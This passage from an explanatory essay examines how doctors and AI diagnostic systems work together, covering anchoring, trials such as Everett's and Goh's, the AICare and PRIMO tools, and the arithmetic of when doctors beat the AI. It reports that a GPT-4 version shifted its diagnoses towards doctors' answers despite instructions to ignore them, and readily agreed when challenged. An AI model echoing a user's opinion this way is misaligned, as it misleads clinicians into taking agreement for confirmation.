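The most practical argument for interaction is that people have different questions. The neurologist wants to know about bleeding, the radiologist about the smaller vessels, and a nurse on the stroke unit about what to watch for overnight. A display that answered all their questions would be too long for any of them to read.

Conversation takes time, however. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise a 2025 trial in which physicians using GPT-4 managed patients' care better on written cases but took longer. For emergencies, Räz and colleagues recommend explanations of only a short phrase, with more detail on request. Time pressure may also be one reason the experts in the Delphi study rated interactivity desirable rather than critical.

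Clinicians also have information that the system lacks, such as Mr Smith's medication. Srinvasan and colleagues describe experiments on 73 datasets for drug design, in which researchers gave neural networks about 100 definitions of chemical structures. One type of network did better with these definitions on 71 datasets and worse on two. Another did better on 63, worse on one and the same on nine. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, a trade news article, reports a small study in which language models improved when researchers gave them a combined list of possible diagnoses from several junior doctors, and the doctors improved when they saw a strong model's list.

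Extra knowledge can also make a model worse. In an older toxicology experiment that Srinivasan and colleagues describe, adding the same definitions raised the accuracy of one system and lowered that of another. Those definitions were standard chemistry, and a doctor's correction may be less reliable because it may rest on a few memorable patients.

For example, suppose a model correctly gives a certain type of patient a 10% risk of deteriorating. A doctor has seen five such patients, and at least two deteriorated. She concludes that the model's estimate is far too low. The probability of this happening by chance is:

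1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 8%

In a hospital with 50 doctors who have each seen five such patients, about four would have the same experience and might ask for the same unnecessary correction. The hospital should therefore collect corrections and test them on other patients before changing the model. But this test would have blocked the asthma correction to the pneumonia model, because that correction would have lowered accuracy on the test records. Someone has to judge whether a correction concerns the pattern in the records or how hospitals produced them.

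The third argument is that disagreement exposes errors. In Trondheim, the specialist went back to infant 8's video because the model's output differed from her assessment. But a disagreement is informative only if the two assessments were made independently, and anchoring can prevent this, because people who see a suggested answer first tend to stay close to it. The obvious remedy is for the doctor to assess the case first. Doraiswamy and Benioff recommend this in an essay for Time, after a team at Duke University tested a tool for finding swelling and tiny bleeds in brain scans. The tool helped expert radiologists find these but also raised false alarms, so the team advised radiologists to read each scan carefully before looking at the tool's output.

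If the doctor answers first, a language model's diagnoses can shift towards the doctor's. *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared cases in which a version of GPT-4 answered before the doctor with cases in which it received the doctor's answers first. In 29 cases of each kind, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the model went first and 48% when the doctor did, although the team had instructed the model to ignore the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues relate this to how developers train language models to give answers that people rate highly, since people may prefer answers that agree with them.

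When a model repeats a doctor's opinion, she may take it as confirmation. In one case, the model stated that a patient had a fever. The doctor objected, and the model immediately agreed with her, because the patient's temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C) and a fever starts at 100.4°F. The doctor was right, but a model that agrees too readily might have done so just as quickly if she had been wrong.

As a simple partial remedy, the doctor and the model could each answer before seeing the other's answer, so that neither anchors on the other. The software would run the model in a separate session and then compare the two answers. The model could still change its answer to match the doctor's in the discussion that follows, but the screen could keep the original visible.

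### Trials of doctors and AI working together

Everett's team designed its trial in response to a 2024 study by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, which gave some physicians ordinary access to GPT-4 and found no significant improvement in their diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for physicians who used only conventional resources. One suggested explanation for the lack of improvement was that the physicians lacked experience in writing prompts.

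Everett and colleagues therefore wrote instructions for GPT-4 that gave its exchanges with doctors more structure. The doctor and the model each analysed the case. The model then produced a table of the suggested diagnoses, showing whether the doctor or the model had proposed each one and what evidence supported or contradicted it. Doctors could discuss any of this with the model. The table is close to Tim Miller's proposal, except that the model also gave its own ranking.

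The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025, so the model is much weaker than those of late 2026. The 70 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each, they proposed three diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and recommended next steps. The team randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the model's analysis before answering and 43 to see it after. Other physicians then graded the answers without knowing where they came from.

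| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (median 89.5%) |

Both ways of using AI were significantly better than conventional resources. The difference between them was 3.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), so it's unclear which order is better overall. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). This is some evidence against the advice that doctors should always assess a case before seeing the AI's analysis. But the AI was usually right in these cases, so anchoring on its advice would usually do no harm. The result could reverse with a model that was often wrong.

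When doctors revised their answers after seeing the AI's, their score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In both groups, at least 96% of doctors said the AI had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, so greater confidence did not reliably indicate a better answer.

The result for conventional resources comes from the second-opinion group's initial answers. That group's gain of 6.8 points therefore includes any benefit from looking at the case again, and no group reconsidered its answers without AI for comparison. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between conventional resources and the first-opinion group, because the answers came from different doctors.

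It is unclear how much the dialogue itself contributed. In the second-opinion group, 14 of 43 physicians wrote nothing to the model beyond what the task required, yet all 14 changed some of their answers. The model also failed to display the comparison table in 10% of the second-opinion cases. A group that saw the AI's list without the table or the discussion would have helped to show the dialogue's effect. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement since 2024 to their collaborative design, because both trials used the same cases and doctors without AI scored almost the same. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one, so experience could account for part of the difference.

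*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes AICare, a system that predicts outcomes for patients with end-stage kidney disease and the risk of premature birth. During its development, clinicians rejected a single risk score because it didn't show how a patient's condition had changed. AICare therefore displays the risk over time and lists the factors that contributed most. A doctor can click on a factor to see its history or compare the patient with others, and a language model summarises the findings.

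Sixteen clinicians assessed patients with and without AICare. They found the work significantly less demanding and felt significantly more confident with it, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as without it. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest change in accuracy. If accuracy did not change, the extra confidence is worrying, because doctors who are more confident but no more accurate may be less willing to order another test or ask a colleague.

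The study is more informative about how people used the system. Senior clinicians opened more of the data, tried to find fault with the prediction, and tended to take slightly longer. Junior clinicians clicked less and used the display to organise their own analysis. Clinicians with the least knowledge may therefore scrutinise an interactive system the least. The hospitals already use AICare in daily work, but the study measured performance on set tasks, not patient outcomes.

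Interaction can also make a system more persuasive. Fernandes, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Software Tool for Weight Management Experts (PRIMO)*, tested software that shows how far each of a person's values could change without altering a prediction of successful weight loss. Users can also enter imaginary people and see what the model predicts. The 14 experts' odds of agreeing with the model were 2.5 and 4.0 times as high as with two other types of explanation, although the 2.5-fold difference could be due to chance. The model was wrong about one person in five, so a tool that increases agreement needs to be tested separately on the cases where the model is wrong.

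Bokov and colleagues also cite 2026 reviews that combine many trials. On average, clinicians with a language model do better on several measures of diagnosis than clinicians without one. The size of the benefit varies widely, and the reviews found substantial risks of bias, including a tendency for journals to publish favourable results.

### Why adding a doctor did not beat the AI alone

In the trials by Goh and Everett, doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone, and the radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning did worse than the model. This seems strange, since a doctor can always accept the AI's answer and should be able to correct at least a few of its mistakes. A simplified example shows why it is difficult for doctors to do better than the AI.

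Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. The doctor corrects a share *r* of its 10 wrong answers, but also replaces a share *h* of its 90 right answers with wrong ones. Together they are right in this many cases:

90 + 10r − 90h

To beat the AI, the doctor needs 10*r* to be greater than 90*h*. A doctor who corrects half of the AI's mistakes gains five cases, but loses that gain by wrongly overruling 5 of its 90 right answers. If the AI were right in only 60 cases, the same doctor would gain 20 and could wrongly overrule up to 19 right answers while still doing better than the AI. Doctors therefore have to be more selective about overruling a more accurate AI.

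There is still room for improvement. If the doctor alone is right 75% of the time and the AI 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5% of cases. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 97.5% of the time. In reality, hard cases are hard for both, so the figure would be lower. To get closer to it, doctors need to know when the AI is likely to be wrong, which is why Everett and colleagues suggest that systems should state well-calibrated confidence. Fluent arguments don't help doctors much in spotting errors if the AI's wrong answers come with equally fluent ones.

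Bokov and colleagues gave the doctor's part of the work to language models too. The models played several medical specialists, wrote separate opinions on 190 published cases and then revised a joint report. The joint reports scored higher than the first specialist's opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. The scores came from another language model, which the team had calibrated against physicians' ratings. The researchers caution that such systems use much more computing power, which can improve answers without any discussion, and that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view.

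None of this shows that hospitals could leave diagnosis to AI. In Everett's trial, the difference between the AI alone and the doctors with AI was small enough to be chance. The written cases also included the patient's history, examination findings and test results. For the real patients behind cases like Mr Smith's, a doctor had already decided what to ask, noticed which arm was weak and chosen the scans, so the score for "AI alone" depends on that doctor's work. Language models do much worse when they have to start from incomplete information, as most consultations do.

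The trials show that a hospital that requires a doctor to confirm every AI diagnosis can't assume the doctor will catch most of the errors. It should measure both *r* and *h* for its own staff, because a single accuracy figure for doctors with AI can't distinguish between the two problems. If *h* is the problem, doctors are rejecting good advice, and a clearer statement of the AI's record on similar patients might help. If *r* is too low, they are accepting bad advice, and it may be better to have them record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's.
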